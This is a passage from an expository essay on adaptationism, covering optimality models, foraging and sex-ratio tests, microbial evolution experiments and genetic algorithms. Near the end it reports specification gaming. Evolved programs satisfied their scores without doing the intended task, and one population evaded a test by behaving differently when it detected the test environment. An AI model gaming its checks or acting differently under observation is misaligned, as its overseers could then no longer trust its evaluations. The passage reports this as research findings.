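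Mayr also made a practical argument. Godfrey-Smith (2001), in *Three Kinds of Adaptationism*, quotes his claim that asking about the function of organs has been "the basis for every advance in physiology". The philosopher Daniel Dennett went further in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), calling adaptationist thinking "the heart and soul of evolutionary biology". Dennett compares biologists to engineers who take apart a rival company's machine. The engineers assume each part is there for a reason. They are sometimes wrong, but they could hardly start without the assumption. Godfrey-Smith is unimpressed by the claim that biology has no alternative. Kant thought it absurd to hope for a Newton who could explain a blade of grass by natural laws, yet Darwin published an explanation of that kind less than seventy years later.

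Dennett also disputes the architectural claim. Builders knew other ways to fill the corners under a dome, and on Dennett's account they chose smooth triangles because these gave the mosaics a good surface. If so, the spandrels are adaptations. But this conclusion depends on knowing what other shapes the builders could have used, and biologists seldom know the alternatives for an organism. Grafen's optimization programme has the same gap, since the theorist has to supply the set of possible phenotypes.

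(The paper's style drew fire as well. Queller (1995), in *The Spaniels of St. Marx and the Panglossian Paradox*, answered it with a parody.)

### Whether an optimality model can fail

John Maynard Smith defended optimality models in 1978 by arguing that a test of such a model tests its specific assumptions, not the proposition that nature optimizes. The model makes assumptions about which phenotypes are possible, what quantity selection maximizes and how the trait is inherited. If the prediction is wrong, at least one of these assumptions is wrong, and the biologist tries to find out which. Maynard Smith and Geoffrey Parker took the same position in 1990, writing that the models improve our understanding of adaptations and do not demonstrate that selection produces optimal solutions.

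To a critic, this looks like an admission that the models cannot fail. Suppose a model predicts five eggs per nest and the birds lay four. Five might yield the most young this year but leave the parents less likely to survive and breed again. A biologist can lower the prediction to four by adding this effect on the parents, at the right size, to the model. If the only evidence for the effect is that it gives the right answer, the new model has not passed any test. But the effect also leads to other predictions, either of which could be false. Parents given an extra egg should be less likely to survive, and birds too old to breed again should lay five.

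A particular optimality model can be refuted if its assumptions have consequences beyond the observation that prompted them, but the belief that some optimality model fits the trait can't be refuted this way, because biologists can always try another. Orzack and Sober (1994), in *Optimality Models and the Test of Adaptationism*, point out that the opposing belief has the same problem, because stories about drift and constraint are as easy to invent as stories about usefulness. They conclude that no single trait can settle the dispute and that biologists should count successes and failures across many traits.

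Biologists would first have to agree on what counts as a failed prediction. Orzack and Sober quote three assessments of the same data on sex ratios in wasps. One book described the data as meeting the predictions with "incredible precision", another reported a close fit, and a third author saw "a great deal of scatter".

Maynard Smith acknowledged that optimization methods would be useless if organisms were not well adapted to survive and reproduce. This limits his defence, because the method still depends on a claim about nature, though a weaker one than the claim that nature optimizes.

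### Three kinds of adaptationism

Godfrey-Smith thinks that much of the quarrel comes from running three claims together.

| Kind | Claim | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical | Selection is so powerful, and variation so little constrained, that selection alone explains most outcomes of evolution | Tests of models, comparisons between species |
| Explanatory | The apparent design of organisms is biology's biggest question, and selection answers it | Mostly arguments about which questions matter |
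| Methodological | Looking for good design is the best way to study organisms | The method's record, or success of the empirical claim |

None of the three implies another. Godfrey-Smith suspects that the biologist Richard Dawkins accepts the explanatory claim without the empirical one, although Dawkins does not always write that way. If the neutral theory is right about DNA, selection might account for only 1 per cent of molecular change, and Dawkins could reply that this 1 per cent built eyes. Kimura disliked this attitude because he thought science should look for the truth about all of evolution, not only adaptation.

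Comparisons between species provide evidence about the empirical claim. A dolphin is shaped like a shark, though it is more closely related to a cow. Living in the sea therefore predicts its shape better than its ancestry does, while its ancestry better predicts that it has lungs. A list of such striking resemblances shows that selection can override history, but not how often it does.

No experiment could establish the explanatory claim. Godfrey-Smith accepts that apparent design is especially important in arguments about religion, because it was once the best evidence for a creator. In his view, this makes selection important to philosophy but doesn't give it any more influence on how organisms evolve.

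The methodological claim can hold even where selection is weak. An optimality model gives biologists a definite prediction, and how a trait departs from it may reveal a constraint they would otherwise have missed. But Gould and Lewontin thought the method encourages bad habits, and Lewontin suggested that biology might have outgrown it.

### The test that Orzack and Sober proposed

Orzack and Sober set out to test something close to the empirical claim. They distinguish between claiming that selection played some part in a trait's evolution, that it was an important cause, and that it is a sufficient explanation of the trait, which is locally optimal. They define adaptationism as the view that the third claim is true of most traits above the molecular level. Sickle-cell anaemia shows how much stronger the third claim is than the other two. Selection is an important cause of the frequency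 of the sickle allele, but inheritance keeps some people from having the best phenotype.

For each trait, a biologist builds a "censored" model, which leaves out drift, mutation, migration and genetic constraints. The trait passes if it meets two conditions:

- The model's numerical predictions fit the data, allowing for sampling error. Getting the direction right is not enough.
- Individuals do not differ in how well they fit the predictions.

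The hawk-dove game shows why the second condition is there. If half the animals always play hawk and the rest always play dove, the population matches the model's prediction even though no animal plays the evolutionarily stable strategy.

A female digger wasp (*Sphex ichneumoneus*) chooses about a dozen times in her six-week life whether to dig a nest or enter one that another female has dug. In a New Hampshire population, the proportions of digging and entering matched a model's prediction, and the females did not differ significantly in their mix of the two. Orzack and Sober count this as an optimal trait. The same model failed in Michigan. In another wasp, *Nasonia vitripennis*, the sex ratios of 12 strains mostly differed from the optimum but changed in the predicted direction, and some strains fitted the model better than others. Selection was an important influence on these sex ratios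 but was not sufficient to explain them.

After looking at hundreds of published tests, Orzack and Sober found only these two sets of studies with the data they needed. They thought 40 or 50 such studies would be enough, and that adaptationism would be correct if, for example, 45 of 50 traits passed.

The philosopher Robert Brandon and the biologist Mark Rausher objected in 1996 that the test favours selection, because a selection-only model passes if it fits the data, even if a drift-only model would fit equally well. Orzack and Sober say that biologists need more evidence when two models fit, but Godfrey-Smith agrees with the critics that Orzack and Sober's main statement of the test leaves this out. He would compare a selection model with others of similar complexity, such as a detailed model of drift, to see which predicts best. He also would not count a stable mixture of hawks and doves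 as evidence against empirical adaptationism, because selection explains the mixture.

Nobody has a list of an organism's traits, so it is also unclear what the 50 traits would be a sample of. Orzack and Sober counted three sex-ratio behaviours in *Nasonia* as one because they were correlated, but admit that they have no general rule for counting. The result can even depend on how a biologist describes a single animal. In *One Kind of Adaptationism*, Novick borrows an example from the philosopher Tim Lewens. An animal runs on its hind legs and would do best with long hind limbs and short forelimbs, but its development allows only four long limbs or four short ones. Selection eliminates the short-limbed type, which leaves the best available version of the trait if the trait is the length of all four limbs, but the worse version if it is the length of the forelimbs.

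Novick also raises an objection from Mingjun Zhang, that a model can predict the outcome correctly and still omit a necessary cause. In Wright's shifting-balance process, drift carries a small population across a fitness valley before selection takes it up the higher peak. A selection-only model that includes the winning type predicts that the type will spread, just as it would in a large population that had the type from the beginning. The model fits both cases equally well, even though the small population would never have produced that type without drift.

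The test still has some value despite these objections. Repeated failures would be hard for an adaptationist to explain away. Repeated successes would show that selection usually finds the best of the available options, though not how those options came to be available. *Optimality Explanations* notes, however, that few if any biologists use optimality models to test adaptationism in practice.

### What the models are for

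In *Optimality Modeling in a Suboptimal World* (2008), the philosopher Angela Potochnik distinguishes using an optimality model to claim that selection was the only important influence on a trait (the strong use) from using it only to describe selection's part correctly (the weak use). Only the strong use requires adaptationism to be true, and she argues that biologists usually have a different aim. Sometimes they use a model only to find out whether selection could have produced a trait at all.

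The way biologists test their models supports this reading. Male dung flies wait at cowpats for females to arrive. Parker found that the times they stay follow an exponential distribution, meaning that a male is equally likely to leave in the next minute however long he has waited. He then measured how often females arrive at pats of different ages and how long a male takes to find a new pat. Given these figures, males that stay for different times have equal opportunities to mate. Parker's measurements tested the model's account of what makes a male successful, as the weak use requires.

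A weak model can still be a bad one. Running on two legs might serve a kangaroo better than hopping, but the first changes towards running would make it worse at getting about. A model that ranks running above hopping could be right about the advantage but useless for predicting how kangaroos move. Potochnik therefore requires biologists to include any constraint that greatly alters the outcome, and to check that selection acts on the trait.

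A model that fails can also be informative. Under the model for the wasp *Nasonia*, a second female that lays eggs in the same host should adjust her share of sons to the size of the first brood. Orzack found in 1986 that the wasps did this poorly, and he suggested that they rely on a chemical trace of the first female, which is too faint to detect when her brood is small. That explanation still needed evidence, but the discrepancy would not have been apparent without the model.

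Potochnik defends the models by giving up the claim that critics attacked. As she says, widespread success in the weak use would show only that selection often plays some part, so it would not be evidence for MAX-C.

### Recent arguments

Lewens expanded the list of adaptationisms to seven in 2008. Novick replies that there is really only one, the explanatory kind, and that the others depend on it. If 45 of 50 traits passed Orzack and Sober's test, that result would answer the question of why organisms have those 45 traits instead of the available alternatives. A developmental biologist could accept the result and still ask why other alternatives never arose. For example, animals have evolved many kinds of fins and many kinds of limbs, but limbs evolved from fins only once. One proposed reason is that the gene networks that build them are easy to modify at their edges but hard to modify at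 their core. To use the 45 successes as an argument against this biologist, an adaptationist also has to claim that the first question matters more than the second.

Novick applies the same argument to methods. Looking for good design may be the best way to find adaptations, but it is the best way to begin studying evolution only if adaptations are the main thing worth finding. Novick would abandon adaptationism without putting a rival doctrine in its place. Sandy Boucher, who criticized this proposal in 2025, treats adaptationism as a stance, an orientation towards research that is compatible with many beliefs about organisms. On this view, disagreement over which questions matter can help science progress.

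Novick's argument damages adaptationism as a programme for biology more than it damages the claim that selection optimizes. Novick grants that the modest reading of the 45 successes is an empirical claim, as long as it can be defended against objections like Zhang's. That reading is enough for MAX-C, because MAX-C compares organisms only with the feasible alternatives and does not explain why the others never became feasible.

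## How well optimality models predict animals and microbes

Biologists usually test MAX-C one trait at a time, by comparing an optimality model's prediction with what organisms do. The model may get only the direction of a change right, for example that birds feed for longer in each bush when bushes are further apart. It may get the actual value right, such as the number of minutes a bird stays, or it may predict the value better than a rival model does. Models of feeding have a much better record on direction than on value.

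### The marginal value theorem

In 1976 the ecologist Eric Charnov worked out how long an animal should feed in one patch of food before it moves to the next. His model uses a gain curve, G(t), the amount of food the animal has collected after t minutes in a patch. The curve rises steeply at first and flattens as the patch empties. The model also uses the travel time between patches, T, during which the animal collects nothing. The animal's long-run rate of gain is G(t)/(T + t).

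As long as the patch yields more per minute than this average, staying another minute raises the average. Once the patch yields less, staying lowers it. The best time to leave is therefore when the current rate of gain has fallen to the average:

G′(t) = G(t)/(T + t)

A straight line drawn on a graph of the gain curve also shows this time. The line starts on the time axis, T minutes before the animal arrives, and is as steep as it can be while still touching the curve. It touches the curve at the best time to leave, and its slope is the highest possible rate of gain. If patches are further apart, the line starts further back and touches the curve later, so the animal should stay longer.

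Biologists have applied the theorem to much more than food. *How optimal foragers should respond to habitat changes* (2013) lists clutch size, mating duration and when a virus bursts its host cell. One of the best-known tests is Parker's study of male dung flies, in which a "patch" is a female. The longer a male mates, the more of her eggs he fertilizes, because his sperm displace those of earlier males, but each extra minute adds less than the one before. Guarding her while she lays and then finding another female takes him about 156 minutes in total. From this figure and a measured gain curve, Parker predicted that males should mate for about 41 minutes, but they actually mate for about 36.

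If the gain curve has the form A(1 − e^(−t/τ)), where τ measures how slowly returns diminish, an equation in *Foraging Under Uncertainty Follows the Marginal Value Theorem with Bayesian Updating* (2024) gives the best time. Rearranged, it is:

e^(t/τ) = 1 + (T + t)/τ

The maximum gain, A, does not appear, so a richer patch of the same shape should not hold the animal any longer. With T at 156 minutes and τ at 16, the best time is about 41 minutes, as Parker predicted. If males needed only 60 minutes between matings, it would be 30. The same curve shows what a male loses by stopping at the wrong time:

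| Minutes of mating | Rate of gain, compared with the best |
|---|---|
| 10 | 60% |
| 20 | 87% |
| 36 | 99.5% |
| 41 | 100% |
| 60 | 96% |
| 100 | 83% |

Stopping five minutes early reduces fitness by only about half of one per cent, so the observed time is closer to the optimum in fitness than in minutes. In a large population, selection could still act on a difference this small, and the gap may mean the model leaves something out.

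Later versions did little to close the gap. One treats mating as a game in which a male's best copulation time depends on how long other males mate, but this makes virtually no difference to the prediction. In theory, males should also spend less time with virgins, which have no rival sperm to displace. The best times are about 42 minutes with mated females and 11 with virgins. But only about 3 per cent of the females arriving at dung are virgins, and males do not seem to tell them apart, so the best single duration is still 41.5 minutes. *On the copulation duration of the yellow dung fly* adds the male's sperm reserves and the time of day. It predicts differences between males, such as that larger and better-fed ones should mate for longer, so biologists can test more than a single average.

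### Foraging animals

Nonacs (2001), in *State dependent behavior and the Marginal Value Theorem*, reviewed tests of the theorem's numerical predictions of how long animals should stay in a food patch. The animals' behaviour fitted the prediction in three of 26 studies. They usually stayed too long in 19, usually left too early in two, and did both about equally in two. Bluegill sunfish, for example, stayed between 4 and 157 per cent longer than predicted. In another seven studies the theorem failed, but the direction of the error was unclear.

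Animals leave too late more often than too early, which suggests that the theorem omits something rather than being merely imprecise. Nonacs therefore simulated animals that could starve or be eaten as well as feed. In the simulations, a predator hides in some of the patches, so an animal that has fed undisturbed for a while is probably safe where it is, whereas moving to another patch carries a 5 per cent risk of death. The best strategy is then to stay longer than the theorem predicts, by an amount that depends on the animal's energy reserves. The simulations also contradict some of the theorem's qualitative predictions, including that animals should leave every patch at the same density of food.

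Animals sometimes leave too early rather than too late. In *Reward Maximization Assessed Using a Sequential Patch Depletion Task* (2023), rats had to wait before they could switch to a fresh source of reward. They switched less often when the wait was longer, as the theorem predicts, but they did not adjust enough. They stayed too long when the wait was short and left too early when it was long.

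Some theorists instead explain long stays by proposing that an animal seeks an intake that is good enough even if its information is wrong, rather than the highest average intake. By one count, most published tests fit this idea better than they fit the theorem. Nonacs and Dill, replying to an earlier proposal of this kind, argued that "satisficing" is either trivial or a special case of optimal foraging, and that its predictions cannot be tested. A version that predicts longer stays can be tested, but Nonacs's simulations with predators predict longer stays too. Distinguishing the two explanations requires an experiment for which they predict different results, such as one that changes the danger without changing what the animal knows about the food.

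Another model predicts which prey an animal should eat. Suppose a large prey item provides 10 units of energy and takes two minutes to eat, while a small one provides 2 units and takes one minute. If the animal needs eight minutes to find each large item, a diet of large items yields 1 unit per minute. Eating a small item it comes across yields 2 units per minute, so the animal should eat both sizes. If it needs only one minute to find each large item, a diet of large items yields 3.3 units per minute, and the animal should ignore small ones however many there are.

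The ecologists Andrew Sih and Bent Christensen reviewed 134 studies of the optimal diet model in 2001. The model worked well for animals that eat immobile prey, such as seeds, and poorly for those that hunt mobile prey. In its simple form, it treats diet as the predator's choice, but what a predator eats also depends partly on which prey it meets and which escape.

### Sex ratios

Sex ratios are the strongest case for optimality models, because biologists can predict them from very few measurements. If a whole population mates at random, selection favours equal investment in sons and daughters, since members of the rarer sex have more offspring on average. In 1967 the biologist W. D. Hamilton considered what happens when mating is local, as it is in pollinating fig wasps. One or a few females enter a fig and lay their eggs. Their offspring mate inside the fig, and the daughters then fly off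 to find other figs. If there was only one mother, her sons compete only with each other, so she needs just enough of them to mate with her daughters and help them get out.

Suppose instead that N mothers lay equal numbers of eggs in the fig. Each mother gains from her own daughters and from the females that her sons mate with. If a share x of her offspring are sons and the share for every other mother is r, her success is proportional to:

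(1 − x) + x × [(1 − x) + (N − 1)(1 − r)]/[x + (N − 1)r]

The fraction after the multiplication sign is the number of females in the fig for each male. The evolutionarily stable share of sons, which Shuker (2004) also calls "unbeatable", is:

r = (N − 1)/2N

For two mothers, the formula gives one quarter. If both have 25 per cent sons, each scores 1.5. A mother who switches to 50 per cent scores 1.33, and one who switches to 10 per cent scores 1.37. With many mothers, the formula approaches one half.

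Wasps can follow such a rule because unfertilized eggs become males and fertilized ones become females, so a mother can control the sex of each egg. Under this system, inbreeding makes a mother more closely related to her daughters but not to her sons, which lowers the best share of sons. For two mothers in a moderately inbred species, it falls from 25 to 21 per cent.

*Interference Competition and High Temperatures Reduce the Virulence of Fig Wasps* gives typical shares of sons as 10 per cent with one mother, 25 per cent with two and 40 per cent with four. Hamilton's uncorrected formula gives 25 per cent for two and 37.5 for four. But a more detailed comparison by Greeff and Kjellberg (2022), in *Pollinating fig wasps' simple solutions to complex sex ratio problems*, finds a consistent error. They assembled 36 data sets on 25 species and used the formula with the correction for inbreeding.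 The share of sons almost always rises with the number of mothers, as predicted. On average, however, it is 1.5 percentage points too low with two mothers and 4.3 too low with three. Individual mothers also vary more than chance would explain, and a close average can hide this. (Greeff and Kjellberg quote an earlier review which noted that the data fitting Hamilton's theory worst were apparently Hamilton's own.)

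Weak selection for precision partly explains these small errors. A lone mother with 10 per cent sons has 80 per cent higher fitness than one with 50 per cent. But when a mother with 210 eggs shares a fig with another, and her best number of sons is 45, any number from 42 to 48 gives her at least 99.9 per cent of the maximum fitness. The best number also shifts if the other mother lays fewer eggs or more sons than usual. Selection for a general bias towards daughters is therefore much stronger than selection for an exact number of sons.

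A simpler rule could also produce much of the pattern. Fig wasps lay most of their sons first. When several mothers share a fig, each may run out of places to lay before she has produced all her daughters, so the proportion of sons rises without any mother responding to the others. *Non-quantitative adjustment of offspring sex ratios in pollinating fig wasps* (2015) concludes from experiments in China that this shortage of places, not adjustment by the mothers, caused the rise. Greeff and Kjellberg agree that the rule matters but think it cannot be the whole explanation. In 13 species, the number of sons per mother increases when mothers share a fig, which a shortage of places cannot cause. In two of these species, a mother produced more sons when researchers put her with females they had prevented from reproducing.

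Hamilton's theory also applies to *Nasonia*, the wasp whose sex ratios Orzack and Sober found change in the right direction but often miss the optimum. Later work has identified some sources of this variation. In *The quantitative genetic basis of sex ratio variation in Nasonia vitripennis*, Pannebakker, Watt and colleagues (2011) found one region of the genome with a clear association with sex ratio and three with weaker ones. Some of the variation is therefore heritable, and selection has not fixed a single best genotype. Holditch, Ochoa and colleagues (2022) report in *Sperm Limitation Produces Male Biased Offspring Sex Ratios in the Wasp* that a lack of sperm also leads to broods with too many sons, because a mother needs sperm to make daughters.

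Theory predicts how sex ratios should differ between colonies of ants and other social insects. If a queen has mated once, her workers share three quarters of their genes with their sisters and one quarter with their brothers, so they should favour raising females. If she has mated several times, the difference is smaller. Across published studies, these differences in relatedness explain about 21 per cent of the variation in how much colonies invest in each sex, and the number of queens explains about 5 per cent. These effects are substantial for field biology, but most of the variation has other causes.

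### Evolution towards a predicted optimum

A wild population may match an optimality model's predictions for reasons other than selection. With microbes, researchers can calculate the optimum first and then see whether a population evolves towards it.

Ibarra, Edwards and Palsson (2002), in *Escherichia coli K-12 undergoes adaptive evolution*, used a computer model of the bacterium's chemical reactions. The model requires the cell to use up each intermediate substance as fast as it makes it, and sets limits on how fast reactions can run. It then finds the combination of reactions that gives the fastest growth within these constraints. On glycerol, a food this strain had probably never had to compete for, the bacteria at first grew far more slowly than the model predicted. After 40 days, or about 700 generations, their growth rate had risen from 0.23 to 0.55 per hour, close to the predicted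 optimum. A second population reached nearly the same state by a slightly different path. Neither improved over another 300 generations.

*Metabolic gene-deletion strains of Escherichia coli evolve to computationally predicted growth phenotypes* (Fong and Palsson, 2004) reports a larger test, on bacteria that each lacked one gene. Their growth rates rose by 87 per cent on average as they evolved, and the model predicted the final rate in 39 of 50 tests. The individual reactions behind the growth rate are harder to predict. *The Ability of Flux Balance Analysis to Predict Evolution of Central Metabolism* (Harcombe, Delaney and colleagues, 2013) measured them in three evolution experiments and found that predictions worked better the further a population started from the optimum. The model may therefore have succeeded with glycerol partly because the bacteria used it poorly at first.

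Other experiments test predictions of how much of a protein a cell makes. *E. coli* needs certain proteins to use the sugar lactose, but making them takes resources from growth. In *Optimality and evolutionary tuning of the expression level of a protein*, Dekel and Alon (2005) measured how much making the proteins slows growth and, separately, how much using lactose speeds it. They then calculated the best amount of protein for each concentration of lactose. Within several hundred generations, populations evolved to make the predicted amounts.

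Poelwijk, Heyning and colleagues (2011), in *Optimality and evolution of transcriptionally regulated gene expression*, tested the same proteins using one chemical that signals cells to produce them but provides no food, and another that provides food but no signal. This let them create environments in which the cells' normal response was wrong. Where there was plenty of food but no signal, the cells evolved high production in about 200 generations, as predicted. Where there was a signal but no food, production fell, but several hundred generations later than the increases, probably because suitable mutations were rarer.

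The cells did less well when conditions alternated. The ideal was to make more protein in one condition and less in the other, but production evolved in the same direction in both. Poelwijk and colleagues explain that the cells had little to gain from changing the response itself. The optimum for a constant environment therefore predicted evolution in that environment well, but not the evolution of a flexible response.

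### Viruses that stopped short

Chantranupong and Heineman (2012), in *A common, non-optimal phenotypic endpoint in experimental adaptations of bacteriophage lysis time*, report a clear failure. A bacteriophage is a virus that infects bacteria. New viruses start to appear inside the cell at time E and accumulate steadily until the cell bursts at time L. Waiting produces more offspring but delays their release, and in a population growing at rate r, each minute of delay makes them worth less. The phage should choose L to maximize (L − E)e^(−rL), which gives:

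L − E = 1/r

Like Charnov's forager leaving a patch, the phage should leave its host cell sooner when the opportunities elsewhere are better. Chantranupong and Heineman used a fuller version of this model that allows for random variation in when cells burst. For the phage ΦX174, it predicted that the cell would burst 5.5 minutes after the first new viruses formed. After about 120 generations, the interval was still 11.4 minutes.

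Unlike the dung flies, these phages were growing much more slowly than they would have at the optimum. Their population was doubling about 23 times an hour, and the model estimated that it could have doubled four more times. The model also predicted that the interval would lengthen by about three minutes in a related population when researchers made hosts 50 times scarcer, but it did not get longer. A second phage, ST-1, shortened its interval from 10.4 to 8.0 minutes, while the model predicted a drop to 4.7. It also began producing offspring about two minutes earlier, a change that the model did not allow for.

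ΦX174 may not have improved because the gene that bursts the cell overlaps another gene, so many mutations in one also alter the other. The phage did acquire mutations that speed up bursting when it was grown on bacteria it otherwise could not burst. These mutations did not spread on normal hosts, which suggests that they harm the phage in some other way.

Bull and Wang (2010) report in *Optimality models in the age of experimental evolution and genomics* that researchers have traced some failures of optimality models to wrong assumptions about genetics. In other cases, the models predicted the phenotype correctly even though populations evolved it through mutations that decades of genetic research gave no reason to expect. A 2025 review, *Advances in adaptive laboratory evolution applications for Escherichia coli*, describes an example of unexpected genetic changes. Five populations adapted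 to glycerol through changes in an enzyme that processes it and, less predictably, in RNA polymerase, which copies genes throughout the genome.

Another way to test a model is to compare existing variants. *An Optimal Lysis Time Maximizes Bacteriophage Fitness in Quasi-Continuous Culture* (2022) compared phages that burst their hosts at different times and found that those with intermediate times left the most offspring. This shows that an optimum exists, but not that evolution would find it. The paper also notes that optimality theory has "surprisingly little concrete experimental support" for an idea so central to the study of adaptation.

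### The choice of currency and constraints

A prediction's success often depends on the modeller's choice of constraints and of currency, the quantity the organism is supposed to maximize. One study in Nonacs's review followed starlings carrying mealworms to their chicks. The parents often stayed at a feeder longer than the marginal value theorem predicts, but a model in which they maximized the energy available for the chicks' growth predicted their behaviour better. That currency is justified independently of its better predictions, because a parent's fitness depends on whether its chicks survive.

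The choice of what to maximize is less obvious for bacteria. When Ibarra and colleagues grew *E. coli* on glucose, it evolved to grow faster but turned less of each gram of glucose into new cells. A model that maximized this efficiency would have wrongly predicted that it would rise. For Lenski's bacteria, *Mapping the landscape of metabolic goals of a cell* (2016) works backwards from measured reaction rates to the objectives that would make those rates optimal. An earlier analysis had suggested that objectives other than growth might describe these populations better. *On the conditions for shifts in metabolic strategies* (2026) describes a conflict between growth now and growth later, since a cell that keeps proteins ready for other foods or for stress has fewer available for growing. A model could maximize either kind of growth, and it would predict a different cell in each case.

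The model's constraints matter just as much. Ibarra and colleagues used a model that took the rates at which cells absorbed food and oxygen as given. On malate, acetate and succinate, the bacteria already made the best use of what they absorbed, so they started at the optimum by this standard. Yet their growth rates rose by about a fifth during the experiment because they evolved to absorb more. If the modellers had let absorption rates evolve, the same bacteria would have started well below the optimum.

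Modellers can also adjust constraints until a model fits. *Foraging Under Uncertainty* compares two versions of Charnov's theorem. One uses the true travel time and the true rate at which a patch runs out, and the other estimates both from the animals' behaviour. The estimates represent what the animals perceive, and the method penalizes values far from the true ones, but a version with adjustable numbers will usually fit better whether or not the theorem is right. *Principles of evolution guide parametrization of enzyme turnover numbers* (2026) adjusts the speeds of enzymes until a model of optimal growth reproduces what bacteria absorb and release. Many different sets of speeds fit the data, and they imply different reactions inside the cell. Such a model can help in engineering bacteria, but its fit is poor evidence that they are optimal, because optimality is an assumption of the method.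 Ibarra and colleagues did not adjust their model to the growth data, so fitting cannot explain why the bacteria on glycerol ended up near its prediction.

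## Evolutionary algorithms

Engineers have used selection as a search method since the 1960s. They write the objective function themselves, so they can check directly how well selection raises it, whereas a biologist testing an optimality model has to work out what wasps or bacteria might be maximizing.

### A genetic algorithm step by step

Suppose a van cannot carry all of 100 parcels, and an engineer wants the most valuable load within its weight limit. A genetic algorithm searches for one like this:

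1. Encode each possible load as a string of 100 bits, with 1 for a parcel on the van and 0 for a parcel left behind.
2. Create 200 random strings and score each by the total value of its parcels, minus a penalty if they are too heavy.
3. Select pairs of parents, giving strings with higher scores a better chance.
4. Recombine each pair by cutting both strings at the same random place and joining the start of one to the end of the other.
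5. Mutate the offspring by flipping each bit with a probability of 1 in 100.
6. Score the offspring and repeat from step 3.

Some features of evolutionary algorithms have no counterpart in nature. The engineer's score is fixed and ranks every possible string, whereas an organism's fitness can change with its environment and its rivals. The engineer also decides when to stop, for instance when the best score has not risen for 50 generations. The program can keep a copy of the best string so far, so the best score on record never falls, even if recombination breaks up good combinations and lowers the population's mean score, as it did in Moran's two-gene model.

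### A string of 100 ones

The simplest test problem is to find a string of 100 ones, where a string's score is the number of ones it contains. A population of one is enough. The program starts with a random string, copies it, flips each bit of the copy with a probability of 1 in 100, and replaces the string with the copy if the copy's score is no worse.

If k zeros remain, the chance that a copy corrects exactly one of them and changes nothing else is about 0.37k per cent. The last zero therefore takes about 270 trials on average, and the one before it about 135. For a string that starts with 50 zeros, the total is about 1,200 trials. The true average is a little over 1,000, because copies can also improve in other ways. Random guessing would take about 10³⁰ trials on average, because there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible strings.

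The search is fast because each correct bit adds to the score, and the amount it adds doesn't depend on the other bits. If a perfect string scored 1 and every other string scored 0, the same program would search at random and need on the order of 2¹⁰⁰ trials.

### The schema theorem

In 1975 the computer scientist John Holland offered a general explanation of why genetic algorithms work. A schema is a template that fixes some bits and leaves the rest open, such as "1 in position 10 and 0 in position 12". Holland's schema theorem gives a minimum for the expected number of strings that match a template in the next generation:

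m × (f/f̄) × [1 − c × d/(L − 1) − μk]

Here m is the number of strings that match now, f is their average score, and f̄ is the average score for the whole population. The terms in square brackets account for matches lost to recombination and mutation. Recombination happens with probability c and can separate fixed positions that are a distance d apart in a string of length L. Mutation flips each of the k fixed bits with probability μ.

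Suppose matching strings score 10 per cent above average, 70 per cent of pairs recombine, and the mutation rate μ is 0.01. If the template fixes two bits two positions apart, the expected number of matching strings grows by at least 6 per cent. If the bits are 80 positions apart, the theorem guarantees only that the expected number will be at least 46 per cent of the present number. Holland and his followers concluded that genetic algorithms find short, successful templates and combine them into better strings, which is called the building-block hypothesis.

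The schema theorem is correct but does not establish the hypothesis. It covers only one generation, and f is an average over the strings currently in the population, so f can change in the next generation. Price and Grafen raised a similar objection to reading Fisher's theorem as a guarantee of progress. Lee Altenberg argued in 1995 that the schema theorem has no implications for how well a genetic algorithm performs. Altenberg used the Price equation to show that performance depends on whether high-scoring parents tend to have high-scoring offspring.

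An experiment by Melanie Mitchell, Stephanie Forrest and Holland himself also went against the hypothesis. They designed a problem made of building blocks, dividing a 64-bit string into eight blocks of eight and giving points only for blocks that were all 1s. A program that flipped one random bit at a time and kept any change that didn't lower the score solved it in about 6,200 trials on average, while the genetic algorithm needed about 61,000. When a string with a new complete block spread through the population, the 0s elsewhere in that string spread with it and displaced useful 1s.

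### The no-free-lunch theorem

David Wolpert and William Macready proved in 1997 that no search method is better than any other on average over every possible objective function, provided that none tests the same option twice. Suppose there are three boxes, each containing 0 or 1, and all eight ways of filling them are equally likely. Whatever is in the first box, each of the others is equally likely to contain 0 or 1, so no rule for choosing the next box is better than another. Averaged over every objective function, selecting the best strings therefore works no better than guessing or selecting the worst.

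This "no-free-lunch theorem" refutes the idea that genetic algorithms are good at every problem, but it does not show that selection is no better than chance at the problems people or organisms face. For almost all of the functions in the average, a string's score gives no information about its neighbours' scores, as in the NK model at its most rugged. In the measured landscapes of proteins and DNA sites, neighbours' scores are related.

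William Dembski, an advocate of intelligent design, argued from the no free lunch theorem in 2002 that evolution could succeed only if someone had supplied a suitable fitness landscape. But ordinary chemistry is enough to give similar genetic sequences similar fitness, since changing one of a protein's hundreds of amino acids often alters its function only slightly. The theorem also assumes a fixed objective function, and Wolpert and Macready later showed that it does not hold for some problems in which candidates compete with one another.

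### Deceptive problems and novelty search

A problem is deceptive if improvements in the score lead away from the best solution. One example uses a string of 100 bits divided into 20 blocks of five. A block of five ones scores 5, and any other block scores 4 minus its number of ones. The best string is all ones, with a score of 100, but adding a one to a block lowers its score unless it is the fifth. Selection therefore fills most blocks with zeros. A string of all zeros scores 80, and to improve a given block the program has to flip all five of its bits at once, which happens about once in ten billion trials.

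Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley proposed novelty search in 2008 as a way round such traps. It scores each candidate by how much its behaviour differs from that of other candidates, including an archive of earlier ones. They tested it on simulated robots in a maze. When they selected robots for ending up close to the exit, the population usually got stuck in a dead end near it, and only 3 of 40 runs produced a robot that got out. When they selected robots for ending up in places where few others had been, 39 of 40 runs succeeded.

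Novelty search still uses selection, but the score is frequency-dependent, because a behaviour loses its advantage as it becomes common. Lehman and Stanley tested the method on robots in a maze and used the exit only to decide when to stop the search. The method works best when there are few ways to behave differently. After they removed part of the maze's outer wall, robots could score well by wandering off in new directions, and few runs found the exit.

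### When the score and the intention differ

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), by Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and many colleagues, collects researchers' accounts of evolutionary programs that surprised them. In several, selection raised the fitness score without producing what the designer wanted.

In the 1990s Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures to move quickly across the ground. He hoped they would walk or crawl, but some became tall and stiff and gained speed by falling over. Westley Weimer's team used evolution to repair a faulty program for sorting lists. They scored each program on whether the items in its output were in order, and one evolved program passed by always returning an empty list, which has no items to be out of order.

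Charles Ofria tried to stop a population of self-copying programs from evolving to reproduce faster. He tested each new mutant in a separate environment and removed it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Reproduction sped up anyway, because the programs evolved to not copy themselves when they received the test environment's inputs. The test was only one influence on which programs left descendants. Among the programs that passed it, the fastest copiers still had the most offspring, so selection favoured any mutation that helped fast copiers pass.

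### Evolution strategies

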